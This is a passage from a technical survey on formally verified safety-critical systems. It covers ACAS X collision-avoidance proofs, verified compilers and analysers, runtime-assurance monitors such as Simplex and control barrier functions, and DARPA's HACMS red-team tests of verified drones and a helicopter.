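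ACAS X chooses its advice from a huge table of scores. Its designers modelled the two aircraft's movements as probabilities and computed the scores by optimisation, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, estimate that a direct proof would have to cover at least half a trillion cases, and call such a proof infeasible.

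In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore started from the physics and worked out a safe region for each advisory, meaning the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory avoids a near collision. For the advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", the least a pilot can do to comply is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate, then hold it. This traces a parabola followed by a straight line, and every other permitted path is at or above it. The two aircraft avoid a near collision if the intruder stays far enough below or to the side of this path. The researchers proved in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that no near collision occurs if ACAS X issues only advisories whose safe region contains the current situation.

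They needed two versions of each region and proved them equivalent. One quantifies over all future times, which suits the proof, and the other is a list of inequalities that a computer can check quickly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) later used this pair to show how to replace one formula with another in a verified model without repeating the safety proof.

The theorem assumes that both aircraft keep a straight horizontal course, that the intruder never changes its vertical speed and that the sensors are perfect. It also assumes that the pilot begins to comply within five seconds, or within three if the advisory strengthens an earlier one.

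The researchers then compared the regions with run 13 of the actual table, at all 648.6 billion points for which it stores scores. With a pilot delay of three seconds, 2.3% of the points were counterexamples, where the advice fell outside its safe region although another advisory would have been safe. The other 97.7% is not a safety rate, because it includes situations in which no advisory met the conditions.

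In one counterexample, the intruder starts 4,000 feet ahead of the pilot and 600 feet higher, closing at 200 feet per second. The pilot is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute and the intruder is descending at 1,500. If neither changes course, the pilot passes about 560 feet above the intruder. But ACAS X issues "do not climb". The pilot levels off, the intruder keeps descending, and 20 seconds after the start they are only about 30 feet apart in height. Jeannin and colleagues analyzed a similar case and found that a major cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing. The developers began improving that part of the system.

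ACAS X can also err by issuing no advisory. In one such case, the intruder is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet above, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. ACAS X issues no advisory, the pilot climbs for one second, and even the strongest available descent can then no longer prevent a near collision. The vertical separation is 99.84 feet, just under the limit of 100.

Most of the billions of counterexamples come from the model's pessimistic assumption that the pilot follows one advisory forever. In practice, ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second and often holds back a disruptive one until it is needed. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore proved a second set of regions, in which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still correct it. This reduced the number of counterexamples to between 32 million and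 899 million, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations. The remaining counterexamples matter more because they include situations in which the advisory may already have ruled out every safe correction.

In one case, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet above the pilot's aircraft. The pilot is descending at 2,000 feet per minute and the intruder at 3,000. ACAS X advises the pilot to maintain the descent. The strongest descent it can order later is 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder catches up. An instruction to climb or to stop descending would have avoided the conflict, even if the pilot took five seconds to react.

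The comparison took about eight days on a cluster of ten machines with 48 cores each. Jeannin and colleagues describe it as a thorough test of the table but not a verification, because ACAS X interpolates between the stored points in flight and they did not check the values in between. The ACAS X team had independently found the do-not-climb behaviour through simulation. Simulation could not have supplied the safe regions, which hold for any position and speed within the model and can be reused on later versions of the table.

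Cleaveland and colleagues later removed the most restrictive assumption, that the intruder never manoeuvres. They modelled the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently, and proved conditions under which the pilot with ACAS X always has a move that avoids a near collision. They still had to limit how sharply the intruder can accelerate, because escape from a more agile aircraft can't be guaranteed. A version of the system for drones, ACAS Xu, has served as a test case for neural networks that replace the table.

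### From the control law to machine code

A theorem about the braking condition concerns a formula, and a car runs machine code. In aircraft and trains, engineers usually write the control law in a language designed for the purpose and let a program generate the C code. Lustre, which Paul Caspi and Nicolas Halbwachs designed in Grenoble in the 1980s, is one such language. A Lustre program is a set of equations that the computer evaluates once per cycle. The braking rule looks almost the same as it does on paper:

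```
const A = 2.0; B = 5.0; E = 0.1;

node drive (d, v: real) returns (a: real);
let
  a = if d >= v*v/(2.0*B) + (A/B + 1.0)*(A*E*E/2.0 + E*v)
      then A else -B;
tel
```

An equation can also refer to a value from the previous cycle, which is how a program keeps state between cycles. The compiler rejects equations that depend on each other in a circle and works out an order in which to compute the rest. The resulting C code needs no dynamic memory and has no loops of unknown length, so it is unusually easy to analyse and time.

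Airbus has used SCADE, a commercial tool based on Lustre, for flight-control software. Aviation authorities accept SCADE's code generator as qualified for the most critical software, so developers don't have to review the generated C line by line. The authorities base this on how the generator was developed and tested, not on a proof of its correctness. Vélus, a research compiler presented in 2017, does have a machine-checked proof that its generated code computes what the Lustre equations define.

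The C code still has to become machine code. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, the French computer science institute, wrote the CompCert compiler in the proof assistant Coq and proved that it preserves the meaning of programs. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, summarises the original result as a proof that runs from Clight, a large subset of C, to PowerPC assembly, and rules out whole classes of compiler error. The proof guarantees that if CompCert produces assembly code without reporting an error, and the source program has no undefined behaviour, then any observable behaviour of the assembly code is a possible behaviour of the source program. Observable behaviour includes the program's inputs and outputs and whether it terminates, but not how long it takes. Researchers have found bugs in the parts of CompCert outside this proof, but the theorem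 has made it practical to use an optimising compiler where engineers had previously turned optimisation off to keep the machine code recognisable.

CompCert's theorem gives no protection if a C program has undefined behaviour. For example, if the program reads past the end of an array, the language places no limit on what happens next. Somebody has to show separately that the program has no such errors. Astrée, a static analyser that Patrick Cousot and colleagues began developing in Paris in 2001, was built to do this for control software.

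Astrée runs the program on sets of values instead of single values. If v lies between 0 and 70, for example, then v*v lies between 0 and 4,900, and the analyser can confirm that the result won't overflow. Simple ranges fail on the digital filters that smooth sensor readings, because each output depends on the previous two and the estimated range grows every cycle until overflow seems possible. For these filters, Astrée tracks pairs of successive outputs and finds an ellipse that always contains them, which limits the range of the output. It also accounts for floating-point rounding.

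According to its developers, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow or an array index out of range. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no false alarms. The developers then extended the tool to the A380's flight-control software. The absence of run-time errors is a much weaker property than functional correctness, since a program that never braked could still have no run-time errors, but Astrée proved it automatically on a program ten times the size of seL4.

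### Paris Metro line 14

Railway engineers took a different approach, deriving code from requirements through a series of proofs. In the B method, devised by Jean-Raymond Abrial, a developer first writes an abstract model of the software with an invariant and proves that every operation preserves it. For a train, the invariant might be that no two trains can occupy the same section of track. The developer then adds detail in steps and proves that each version refines the last. The final version is simple enough for a program to translate directly into Ada, a language common in safety-critical work.

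Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains, and its safety-critical software was developed in B. Abrial later gave its size as 115,000 lines of B, from which the tools generated 86,000 lines of Ada. The development required 27,800 proofs. The prover completed all but 8.1% automatically, and people completed the remaining 2,250 or so in 7.1 person-months. A later project, the automatic shuttle at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport, was almost twice as large, with 158,000 lines of Ada. People had to complete only 3.3% of its proofs, which took 4.6 person-months.

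Engineers who worked with the method reported in 2007 that testing and nine years of service had revealed no bugs in line 14's proved software, which was still at version 1.0. That is among the best records of any verified software in public use, but the conditions were favourable, because line 14's trains run in one dimension on a closed track, with platform doors that keep people off the rails. The record is also partly due to the hardware. The software ran on a "coded processor", which attaches a check value to each piece of data so that it can detect errors introduced by the processor or the compiler and stop the train.

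### How aviation standards credit a proof

The FAA and its European counterpart normally expect developers of aircraft software to follow DO-178C, a standard published in 2011, and do not certify an aircraft just because its software has a proof. The standard sets objectives for each stage from requirements to executable code, and the number of objectives depends on how bad a failure would be. At level A, where a failure could cause a crash, the developer must test every requirement and show that the tests exercised the code down to each condition in each decision.

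Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that standards of this kind for aircraft, cars and industrial machinery recognise formal methods as a supplement to other verification at the highest levels. For aircraft, a companion document, DO-333, allows a developer to meet a given objective by proof instead of by review or testing. To do so, the developer must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and a method that never reports a property as true when it might be false, and must state and justify every assumption.

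If a proof replaces tests, the developer can no longer measure how much of the code the tests exercised, so DO-333 requires other evidence that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. A proof about source code counts towards the executable only if the developer shows that compilation preserves the proved property, which CompCert's theorem can establish. The developer must still run some tests on the real computer. Airbus had replaced unit tests with proofs for some of the A380's software before DO-333 existed, but doing so saves money only where proving a requirement is cheaper than testing it.

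### Gaps between the links

Each of these results covers one part of the work between physics and machine code. Very few projects have connected all the parts, and errors can arise where one part meets the next.

Proofs in KeYmaera X use real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but computers round. The rounding error is often far too small to matter. But suppose the car stores its own position and the obstacle's as map coordinates in metres, in the common 32-bit floating-point format. Around 5,000,000 m, a normal northing on a European map, neighbouring values in this format are half a metre apart. The gap calculated from two such coordinates can be wrong by half a metre, more than the 19 cm the car had to spare. CompCert would preserve this error in the compiled program. The solution is to bound the rounding error and add that bound to the required gap, but somebody has to notice that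 this is needed.

The physical assumptions are harder to guarantee. The braking proof assumes a braking deceleration, B. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve 4 m/s² instead of 5, the car that should have stopped 19 cm short hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. If the brakes reach the full 5 m/s² but take 0.2 seconds to respond, it hits at about 6 m/s. No proof can establish road conditions in advance. An engineer can put a lower value of B or a delay into the model, and the ACAS X proofs do include a delay for the pilot, but a cautious value makes the car brake earlier in all conditions.

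The gap between model and code is widest when someone wrote the code by hand. One option is to derive the model from the code. Wei and colleagues built a tool that extracts formal models from Java programs and passes them to three different verifiers. They applied it to controllers that a language model had written for two ground robots and an underwater vehicle. Each controller had between about 220 and 620 lines of code. The proofs cover the logic that switches between operating modes, such as normal running and collision avoidance. They apply to the extracted model, so they carry over to the code only if the extraction is faithful.

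Autoware's controller uses trigonometry and filtering that would be very hard to handle in KeYmaera X, so Ishii, in work published in October 2026, adapted a simpler model from earlier work on ground robots. In this model, the next waypoint moves towards the car along an arc, and the controller may choose any curvature and acceleration within certain limits. Ishii proved that the car stays within a narrow band around the arc, and that if it comes within a distance ε of the waypoint, its speed is in the intended range. He also proved that while the car is moving and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of accelerations will take it there.

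To test whether the real code behaves like the model, he recorded Autoware on 163 simulated drives through the Shinjuku district of Tokyo, using two simulators. He cut the recordings into short stretches, each ending at a waypoint, and checked the model's conditions at every step. With ε at 0.2 m and a speed tolerance of 0.8 m/s, Autoware met the conditions throughout and reached the waypoint in 83.9% of stretches in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the more realistic one. At every setting, whenever Autoware met all the conditions, it reached the waypoint. The theorem alone does not imply this result, because it guarantees only that a successful sequence of accelerations exists, not that Autoware will choose it.

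In the other stretches, Autoware either started outside the model's conditions or broke them on the way, so the theorems don't apply. Some violations involved acceleration. The controller was set to limit it to 1 m/s² in either direction and Ishii's model allowed 1.5, but the logs contained values of up to 2.5. Another 7 drives in one simulator and 19 in the other produced no recordings because planning or control had failed. Ishii checked the conditions only after each drive. He reports that the check is light enough to run while the car is moving, so it could become a safety monitor, but he leaves that to future work.

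## Can a small verified monitor keep an unverified controller safe?

A check like Ishii's can run while the vehicle is moving and take control away from a controller that is about to do something dangerous. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Its appeal is that nobody has to prove anything about the controller, which may be a neural network, a large body of planning code or a human being. The proof covers only the much smaller programs that monitor and override it.

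### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described the original design, Simplex, in the mid-1990s. An untrusted controller, built for performance, proposes a command. A monitor compares the command with the vehicle's current state. A backup controller, usually much simpler, computes a command that keeps the vehicle safe, and a switch sends one of the two commands to the motors. As *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains, engineers certify the backup and the switching logic in advance and leave the advanced controller uncertified.

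Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out what the proof has to show. The proof concerns a recoverable set of states, those from which the backup can still prevent an accident, and makes two claims about it:

- From every state in the set, the backup keeps the vehicle in the set.
- The monitor switches to the backup before any command from the untrusted controller can take the vehicle out of the set.

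Together, the two claims imply that the set is invariant, meaning that a vehicle that starts in it never leaves. The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the proof, and a more complex controller doesn't make the proof harder.

### The braking rule as a monitor

For example, the car from the braking proof might be travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The untrusted controller may command an acceleration of 2 m/s², the backup brakes at 5 m/s², and the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. The recoverable set contains every state in which the gap is at least the stopping distance. The braking proof already establishes both claims, with a threshold of 42.8 m at this speed.

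At a gap of 50 m, the monitor allows the request to accelerate because one cycle later the car would have 47.99 m left and need 40.8 m to stop. At a gap of 42 m, the monitor rejects the same request and brakes, and the car stops 2 m short of the obstacle. The car was still in the recoverable set at 42 m, but one cycle of acceleration would have left it with 39.99 m when it needed 40.8 m.

The designer also has to choose when the monitor hands control back. Suppose it does so as soon as a request passes the check again. After 1.2 seconds of braking from 42 m, the car has slowed to 14 m/s and the check allows it to accelerate. It accelerates for a tenth of a second, then has to brake at full force until it stops within a few centimetres of the obstacle. This rapid switching, called chatter, wears out actuators and alarms passengers. A "latched" monitor avoids it by leaving the backup in control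 until a separate condition is met, such as the car coming to a stop.

The threshold so far assumes exact distance measurements. If the measured distance can be wrong by 1 m, the threshold has to rise to 43.8 m. Without the extra metre, a true gap of 42.5 m could read as 43.5 m and pass the check, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 1.8 m/s. But the extra metre also makes the car brake unnecessarily at times, because a true gap of 44.7 m can read as 43.7 m and trigger the brakes with almost 2 m to spare. If the car might also be going 0.5 m/s faster than its sensor reports, the threshold rises by about another 2.1 m.

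For this car, one inequality describes the recoverable set. For an aircraft with many interacting variables, computing the set in advance may be intractable, or may produce a set much smaller than the real one. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre at every step, starting from the state the proposed command would lead to. It accepts the command if the simulated path stays clear and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car, a holding circle for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. This method copes better with changing surroundings, but its result depends on the simulation's accuracy. The simulation also checks only sampled points along the path, so a strict proof needs an extra margin to cover the gaps between them.

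### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex either passes a command unchanged or discards it. A control barrier function allows something in between. It is a function h of the vehicle's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. From every state in the set, the vehicle must also have some available command that satisfies

h′ ≥ −γh,

where h′ is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions in place of γh.) The inequality lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. At each step, a filter finds the command closest to the requested one that satisfies the inequality.

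For the car, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance, d − v²/(2B). Its rate of change under acceleration a is −v(1 + a/B), so the inequality becomes

a ≤ B(γh/v − 1).

With γ = 3 per second, the acceleration limit at 50 m is 2.5 m/s², so the filter passes the request for 2 m/s² unchanged. At 46 m the limit is −0.5 m/s², so the car slows gently. At 42 m the filter brakes at 3.5 m/s², where Simplex would brake at 5 m/s². The filter brakes more gently than Simplex but intervenes earlier, starting at about 49 m instead of 42.8 m. A larger γ would delay the intervention and make the braking harsher.

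The Robotarium, a laboratory where anyone can submit code over the internet to control a group of small robots, uses this method. Its operators could not check every program by hand, so a barrier filter changes the commands just enough to prevent collisions.

The theory assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, but real computers issue commands at intervals. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which applies barrier functions to automated laboratories run by AI, points out that the state can drift between a command and its completion. Researchers also disagree about whether these filters chatter. Hobbs and colleagues say the filters eliminate chatter but require more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) instead lists chatter among their problems, along with the computation needed to solve an optimisation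 problem at every step, and favours Simplex for small computers with tight deadlines. Both may be right if the filter is smooth in continuous time but chatters when a computer samples it too slowly.

### Deriving the monitor from the proof

A programmer who writes the braking check by hand can get it wrong. The check also covers only the controller's commands, while the proof relies on assumptions about the brakes and the road too. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addressed both problems by deriving the monitor from the verified hybrid system model.

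The derivation starts with a dL formula, ⟨step⟩(x = x⁺), that expresses whether the model allows what just happened. Here "step" stands for one pass through the car's program, x for the old values of its variables and x⁺ for the new ones, so the formula is true if the model can get from the old values to the new ones in one pass. ModelPlex uses a proof to turn this formula into arithmetic without programs or differential equations, which a computer can evaluate while the car is moving.

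For the car's controller, the result is essentially the Simplex check: the new acceleration must be −B, or it must be A with the gap above the threshold. For the physics, the monitor checks that some time t of at most 0.1 seconds satisfies

v⁺ = v + a·t and d⁺ = d − v·t − a·t²/2,

and that the car isn't reversing. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the speed falls by 0.4 m/s in a full cycle instead of 0.5, and this second check fails. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives this as a main difference from Simplex: ModelPlex monitors come with a proof of their own correctness, and they check compliance with the whole model as well as the controller's decisions.

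The alarm may come too late, though. The car needs 50 m to stop on the wet road, but the wetness may become apparent only when the car starts to brake at 42 m.

A monitor that checks exact equations would also fail constantly with real sensors, because their measurements always contain some error. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) therefore extends ModelPlex to uncertain measurements and keeps the proof that the system is safe whenever the monitor's conditions are met.

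The derived monitor is still a formula about real numbers and has to be turned into machine code. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) automates this step and proves that the safety result still holds for the machine code. It replaces real arithmetic with machine arithmetic on intervals that always contain the true value. Rounding can then cause a needless intervention but can't make the monitor miss a dangerous state, which deals with errors like the half-metre one in the map coordinates. CakeML, a compiler verified in the proof assistant HOL4, produces the machine code. To avoid having to trust KeYmaera X, the researchers also built a verified checker for its proofs in Isabelle/HOL. They tested the resulting controller and monitors on off-the-shelf robot hardware.

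Safety still depends mainly on whether the physical world behaves as the model assumes, and the monitors check this during operation. The processor and the sensors remain in the trusted computing base.

### Languages for writing monitors

Many teams have no hybrid system model to derive a monitor from, and write the condition directly. Copilot, which NASA developed with the company Galois, is a language for this purpose. Its basic object is a stream, a value that the monitor samples again and again. The braking rule, simplified slightly, looks like this:

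```
gap   = extern "gap"
speed = extern "speed"

trigger "brake"
  (gap < speed*speed/10 + 1.4*(0.01 + 0.1*speed))
```

Copilot translates this into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory, which suits small flight computers. If the condition becomes true, the code calls a function named "brake", which the developer writes separately.

CopilotVerifier, the tool described in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*, checks the translation from stream description to C code by showing that the two start in matching states and that every step keeps them matching. Developers have to repeat the check for each new monitor, but they don't have to trust the translator. The check doesn't establish that the braking formula is right or that "brake" works.

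Metric first-order temporal logic is a language for rules that combine data with deadlines, such as "every drone that reports a low battery lands within 60 seconds". In 2019 Joshua Schneider, David Basin and colleagues used Isabelle/HOL to verify a monitor for it. Their proof covers the monitoring algorithm, so it applies to every rule the monitor accepts. They generated an executable program from the verified algorithm, compared its output with that of two unverified monitors, and found discrepancies. The verified monitor's memory use depends on the rule and the data, so it is better suited to analysing logs or supervising from the ground than to running on a small flight computer.

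### A robot for nuclear inspection

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a runtime assurance system built for an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot intended for routine inspections at a British nuclear site. The robot navigates with standard packages from the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robot software. These packages are unverified and rely on probabilistic estimates of the robot's position. A separate safety function has one rule, which is to stop the robot if a laser scan shows an obstacle within 5 cm.

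The researchers wrote the rule as a very small program that reasons about "beliefs". They used a model checker to show that whenever the program believes the robot is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. A second component sits between the navigation software and the wheels. The researchers modelled it in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the model replaces every speed command with zero once the safety function requests a stop, and otherwise forwards commands unchanged. The robot runs a Python version, which the proof does not cover.

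In a simulated nuclear store, the safety function triggered so often that the researchers had to adjust the navigation settings. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle inside the limit.

The verified part of this system is small. The code that turns laser readings into the belief "too close" is unverified, and "eventually" sets no deadline. Unlike the braking threshold, the 5 cm rule does not depend on speed. A robot moving at 1 m/s would have to brake at 10 m/s², about the acceleration of gravity, to stop within 5 cm, even with no delay. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that there is no time limit and that the navigation and safety systems share a laser scanner and a computer with an unverified operating system. They propose separate hardware for a final version.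 Where the two systems must share a computer, a verified kernel could at least prevent the navigation software from overwriting the safety function.

### The F-16 and the aviation standard

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force had begun fitting the system in 2014.

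Auto GCAS is a Simplex design in which the pilot is the untrusted controller. The system repeatedly predicts the path of its single recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, and compares it with a digital terrain map. Hobbs and colleagues describe its manoeuvres as verified in advance but report no formal proof of its software. The rescue is therefore evidence for the architecture, not for machine-checked proof. One rescue is also weak evidence of how often the system fails. Test pilots trusted it more when they knew it was 98% reliable.

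In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, its first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. The standard is based on Simplex and offers a way to certify an aircraft whose main controller nobody can verify to current standards, by verifying the monitor, the backup and the switch instead. It also covers aircraft with several backups, such as separate ones for avoiding other aircraft, avoiding the ground and staying out of no-fly zones. A 2021 revision widened the title from unmanned aircraft to aircraft systems in general and allowed for other kinds of filter.

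Using several backups creates a new problem, because two may need to act at once. One design built around the standard deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so it may leave the permitted area to avoid hitting the ground. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

### When the argument fails

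A monitor can't keep a vehicle safe if the vehicle has no safe fallback. A car can usually brake, but stopping on a motorway or a level crossing is itself dangerous, and Benjumea and colleagues make the same point about a robot that halts beside a hazard. Good fallback controllers can also be hard to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) argue that the fallback controller need not be verified in advance. It proposes a complete escape plan at every step, and a runtime check tests whether the plan is safe. If a new plan fails, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed. The researchers used this method to prevent collisions among simulated F-16s whose neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. They still needed an accurate model of the aircraft and a safe initial plan.

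A fallback can also keep the vehicle safe but prevent it from completing its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work in this area focuses on avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It proposes also checking whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget.

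Bad state estimates are harder to handle, because the monitor often depends on the same sensors as the controller it supervises. Most published methods bound the error and prove safety for every error within the bound, as the extra metre did for the car. Robust barrier functions do this for disturbances such as wind. If the possible disturbances form a shape with flat sides and corners, the filter needs to check only the corners. Auto GCAS also tests its own subsystems and doesn't act if a system it relies on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. But no distance margin helps if perception misses the obstacle altogether, which is an acute problem with learned perception.

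The third weakness is that needless interventions can lead users to switch the monitor off, which removes the protection entirely. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do this. Its requirements therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to define a nuisance recovery as one that begins more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller margins for low flying, or turn the system off.

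A car's designers would need a similar study of drivers and passengers, and a different limit. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller would do the job or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. A monitor, a backup and a switch add parts that can fail, and they give an attacker more software to attack.

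## Have verified systems held up under attack and in use?

Every proof depends on assumptions that an attacker can try to break. From 2012 to 2017, DARPA tested what verified vehicles could withstand by paying skilled people to attack them, in a research programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The premise was that vehicles built with formal methods would lack many of the bugs that attackers exploit. DARPA had the vehicles attacked before and after the formal-methods work and published the results, so HACMS is about as close to an experiment as this field has come.

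### Paired vehicles and a team of attackers

HACMS paired each research vehicle, which every researcher could examine, with a military vehicle that only people with ties to its owner could work on. The Air Team included Rockwell Collins (now Collins Aerospace), Galois, Boeing, the University of Minnesota and seL4's developers. It had a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter. The Ground Team had an Army research robot and a self-driving truck for heavy equipment, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. Researchers developed their tools on the research vehicle, and engineers who knew the military vehicle then applied them to it. Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, so HACMS also tested whether people other than the inventors could use the methods.

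The attackers, called the Red Team, were professional penetration testers. For each assessment they had six weeks and access to all the source code and design documents. They had to break in remotely, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because a single one can hit many vehicles over a wide area at once.

The Red Team first attacked the original vehicles, and by February 2013 it had taken control of every research platform. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, report that the attackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves. The helicopter was no more secure.

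### Three phases

The researchers then had three 18-month phases to rebuild the software. At the end of each phase, they gave working vehicles back to the Red Team.

In Phase 1, the Air Team rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* puts the whole program at about 100,000 lines. Galois designed two languages for the job, Ivory and Tower. An Ivory program generates C code, and Ivory's type system rejects programs that could misuse memory. For example, it records the length of each array and accepts only indexes within that length. It also rejects functions that return a pointer to memory that is about to be freed, and Ivory has no null pointers. Tower describes concurrent tasks and the channels between them. It generates the C code that connects the tasks, along with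 a model of the architecture for other tools to analyse.

Fisher and colleagues list three properties that the team proved about the new quadcopter:

- It is memory-safe.
- It drops any message that is malformed or fails authentication.
- If a valid message reaches it, the motor controller eventually acts on that message.

The last property doesn't guarantee that a message arrives, since an enemy can jam the radio. The quadcopter also lacked some of its old functions, and only about 80% of its waypoint navigation worked. After six weeks the Red Team had not found a way in, and a penetration testing expert at DARPA said the quadcopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

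In the second phase, the team deliberately included some unverified software, because few real projects can afford to rewrite all of theirs. It gave the quadcopter a second computer, the mission computer, to handle communication with the ground. The mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for the critical code and one for Linux and a camera program. DARPA gave the Red Team root access to Linux, which let them run anything they liked there, but they could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. In one test they attacked from inside the partition while the quadcopter was in the air, which destroyed the camera program but affected nothing critical to flight.

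Boeing rebuilt the helicopter in a similar way. Its mission software was about 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux. Boeing's engineers first put all of it, unchanged, into a virtual machine on seL4. That added no security by itself, but it let them move the critical functions out one at a time. They rewrote the flight-control software in Ivory and left the camera software and the data recorder in separate Linux partitions. They also added a component that authenticates messages from the ground and another that checks whether a ground station may give a particular command. The helicopter flew with this software on 24 July 2015, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in its handling. As before, the Red Team had six weeks and root access and failed to break out.

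For the final flights, in the third phase, the team added a geofence, a runtime monitor that keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. For the helicopter, this area was a rectangle. The geofence rejects any uploaded route that leaves the rectangle. During flight, it also checks the helicopter's position and velocity against the boundary and makes it loiter if it is about to cross.

The helicopter's final demonstration took place on 9 February 2017. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the Air Team's final report, describes two attacks. In one, the Red Team put a virus on a tiny computer and plugged it into the USB socket that normally holds the data recorder's drive. The device posed as a keyboard and repeatedly typed a command to stow the camera. The attack worked on the original software, which had no internal barriers, but in the new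 software seL4 confined the virus to the data recorder's partition.

Boeing simulated the other attack, in which a supplier had hidden malicious code in the camera. In one mode, the helicopter circles whatever point its camera is aimed at. The altered camera software reported a point on a mountain outside the permitted area, and the geofence stopped the helicopter before it got there.

In April 2017 the team gave a similar demonstration with the quadcopter. On an unverified version of the software, attackers entered the Linux partition over Wi-Fi and used a flaw to reach memory outside it. They replaced the encryption keys, locked out the operator and landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". When they tried the same attack on the verified version, they found only blank memory. They then crashed Linux with a program that copies itself until the computer runs out of resources. The quadcopter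 kept flying, and the operator restarted Linux by radio within seconds.

### How strong the evidence is

The HACMS results show that the rebuilt quadcopter's combination of authentication, isolation, a memory-safe language and proofs worked, but not how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, so authenticating its messages alone would probably have stopped the first hijacking. HACMS also had no comparison vehicle with the same careful design and a conventional microkernel but no proofs.

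The attacks were also few and short. Fisher and colleagues describe three on the rebuilt aircraft, one in the first phase and two in the second, each lasting six weeks. A team with an even chance of breaking in each time would still fail all three times in one case out of eight (0.5³ = 0.125). The attackers worked without the AI tools that can now search code for faults.

The root-access tests are better evidence than the remote ones because the attackers started with access inside the vehicle that they would otherwise have had to gain first. seL4's integrity theorem also predicts the result for any program the attackers could have run, which no number of trials could establish. The tests checked some of the theorem's assumptions, such as that the engineers had configured the partitions correctly.

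### What the team had proved

The strength of the evidence varied a lot from one part of the aircraft to another, although DARPA's summaries can give the impression that the whole aircraft had been formally verified.

The seL4 kernel had the strongest proofs, but they may not have applied to the helicopter. Boeing had replaced the helicopter's old mission computer with one based on an Intel Core i7, because seL4 needed hardware support for virtual machines that the old processor lacked. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an October 2018 paper by seL4's developers, lists the proofs current at the time, all for 32-bit Arm processors. So the helicopter seems to have flown a version of seL4 that shared much of its code with the verified one but had no finished proof.

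Accounts differ on whether memory safety was formally proved for Ivory code. Fisher and colleagues write that the team proved the quadcopter memory-safe. Rockwell Collins claims that Ivory generates memory-safe C but calls the formal proof of this "work-in-progress". Its claim rested on the design of the type system and on inspecting and testing a fairly simple compiler.

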